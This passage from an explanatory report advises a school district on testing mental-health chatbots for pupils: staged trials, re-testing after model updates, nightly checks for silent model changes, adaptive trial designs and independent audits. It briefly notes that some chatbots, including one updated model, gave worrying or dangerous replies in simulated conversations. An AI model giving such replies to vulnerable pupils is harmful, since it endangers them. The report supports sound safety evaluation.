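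The whole plan takes nearly three years, and some of the pupils who could have benefited will have left school by then. A district can save time by starting at stage 3 if another district has already published a good stage 2 trial of the same product with similar pupils. It shouldn't shorten stage 3, because a school year is barely long enough to see whether pupils become dependent. The first few weeks may not be typical because users are still learning the product, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends allowing for this learning time.

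### When a new model makes old evidence void

The rule of three applies to one version of a chatbot at a time. If 4,000 pupils use each of three versions for a term and nobody is harmed, the average rate of harm across all three is probably below 1 in 4,000. The upper limit for the newest version alone is still about 1 in 1,300, unless the district has good reason to think that version is at least as safe as the others.

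Versions can differ a good deal. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* compared nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations and found worrying behaviour in many of them, but less in newer models. Updates therefore often improve a chatbot, though the GPT-4o update did not. Researchers also often fail to record which version they tested, so a school can't tell whether the results apply to the product it is buying. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies in which 99.3 per cent tested closed models without giving enough information to identify the version.

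How much the district has to repeat should depend on what has changed:

| Change | Earlier evidence that still counts | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected helpline number | Nearly all of it | A check that the new number appears |
| New instructions or filters | Most evidence about how pupils use the chatbot | All the simulated tests, on the old and new versions |
| A new underlying model | Whether pupils use it and whether staff answer alerts, but not how often it gives dangerous replies | All the simulated tests, ratings by counsellors who don't know which version they are reading, and a few weeks of stage 2 supervision |
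| A new feature, such as voice or memory, or a new group of users | Only what the change can't plausibly affect | Stage 1, then stage 2 |

Tessa's generative feature would have fallen in the last row, because it replaced checked sentences with new ones.

The district also has to know when the chatbot has changed. In 2024 Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch a supplier that alters its model without notice. This is a good idea, but at the 5 per cent level an unchanged chatbot would set off a false alarm about once every 20 nights. The district could use a stricter threshold or combine results from several nights. At 200 simulated conversations a night, five nights would provide 1,000.

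### Products that change faster than trials

Makers can object that the chatbot a three-year plan starts with will no longer be on sale when the plan ends. Diana Zuckerman, who wants stricter rules, sees the same difficulty but would draw the opposite conclusion from it. She told the FDA's committee that a system that changes constantly is nearly impossible to evaluate.

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, propose testing the whole system, including its users, its staff and the process for updating it, instead of one frozen model. The model could change during the trial while researchers kept measuring results, and they could include a control group to find out what the system caused. They point out that early drug trials have used adaptive designs for more than 30 years, with researchers changing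 how they assign patients as results come in.

The district could do this by holding a new lottery each term to give some pupils the current version of the chatbot and others the workbook. With 500 new pupils in each group each term, it would have compared 1,500 with 1,500 after three terms. This would measure the average effect of offering a chatbot that the maker updates under agreed rules, which is close to what the district is buying. The result would be less informative about the latest version, so each update would still need the safety tests.

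Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks of continual change may outweigh the benefits for fully autonomous systems with no human in the loop. A chatbot that answers a pupil at midnight with nobody monitoring the conversation is such a system. For stages 2 and 3, the district should ask the maker to keep one version running for the whole term or year, except for urgent safety fixes. The drawback is that pupils may miss a better model for several months. Some makers will also be unable to promise this because another company controls the underlying model.

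Nicholas Jacobson told the committee that developers should keep testing their own products, with the FDA auditing how they do it. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted makers to let independent researchers run their own tests. The district needs similar independent testing, because a maker has a reason to call an update minor. If the maker can neither keep a version unchanged nor let outsiders test each new one, the district can limit the chatbot to classroom use with a counsellor present.
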